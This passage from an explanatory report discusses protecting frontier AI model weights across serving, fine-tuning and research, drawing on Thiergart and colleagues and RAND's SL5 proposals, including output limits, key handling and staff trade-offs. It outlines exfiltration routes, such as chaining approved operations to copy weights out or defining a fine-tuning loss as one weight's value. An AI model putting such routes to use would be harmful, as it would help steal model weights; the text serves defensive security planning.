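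All the uses can run on the same chips and firmware, start from the same base operating system, and share one service for checking attestation reports. They can also share the key server's software, the tools that build and sign programs, and the release log. None of these depends on whether a program answers questions or records activations. But each program needs its own key rule and its own limits on output, because a fine-tuning or research program has to release things that a serving program must not.

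Because the uses share their lower layers, a bug in the common operating system would expose the weights in every use at once. Thiergart and colleagues guard against such shared flaws only where traffic leaves a building, by requiring two encryption devices in series from different suppliers.

Their draft also shows how putting research under the same strict rules as serving would slow it down. It bans interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights, so staff must test and sign all code before it runs there. A researcher would have to repeat that process each time a result suggested a new idea to try. Signing individual operations is also not enough, because an attacker who controls the host might run harmless, approved operations, such as copying a block of numbers and adding two blocks, in an order that moves the weights into an output file. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that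 the chip's firmware could allow only approved sequences, or that developers could bundle operations into larger units and check each unit as a whole. They leave open whether such controls can work for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research.

A single platform can cover every use only if the developer either restricts research almost as tightly as serving or accepts the research program's level of risk for every use. Using separate keys on a shared base avoids that choice, but the developer has more rules to maintain.

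### What a developer's own staff give up

Engineers who cannot read their own model's weights cannot open a checkpoint in a notebook to find out why a layer is producing strange numbers, average two versions to see whether the result is better, or convert the model to a new format with an untested script. For each of these everyday tasks, they have to request to run an approved program instead.

RAND suggests interfaces that return some of this freedom. Approved researchers could run any code they like on a server that sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, perhaps with a limit of one gigabyte a month per person. For fine-tuning, trusted researchers could send in the model's inputs and receive the results of its final layer, then send in gradients for that layer and receive gradients for the inputs. They could not choose how the program calculates its error. If they could, they could define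 the error as the value of one weight, read the answer and repeat this for the next weight. RAND would also let up to 50 people work freely with the weights in a sealed room, as long as no storage device enters or leaves.

Some experts RAND consulted thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others considered such a large cut unnecessary or impractical. The experts also disagreed about limits on output, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

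Staff would also be unable to recover a model if its key were lost, because RAND wants no spare keys or recovery procedure at SL5. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Developers can make such a loss unlikely by keeping the key in several enclaves, but they would have to accept that nobody could recover the model if every enclave failed.

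Even then, hiding the weights would not stop insiders from misusing the model through the programs that remain. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models restrict misuse by everyone inside the company, including the chief executive. Hiding the weights also would not protect the methods used to develop the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways in which such knowledge can leak and proposes a separate set of five security levels for it. A training technique may be simple enough to pass on in a short conversation, and the engineers who write the training program have to know it.
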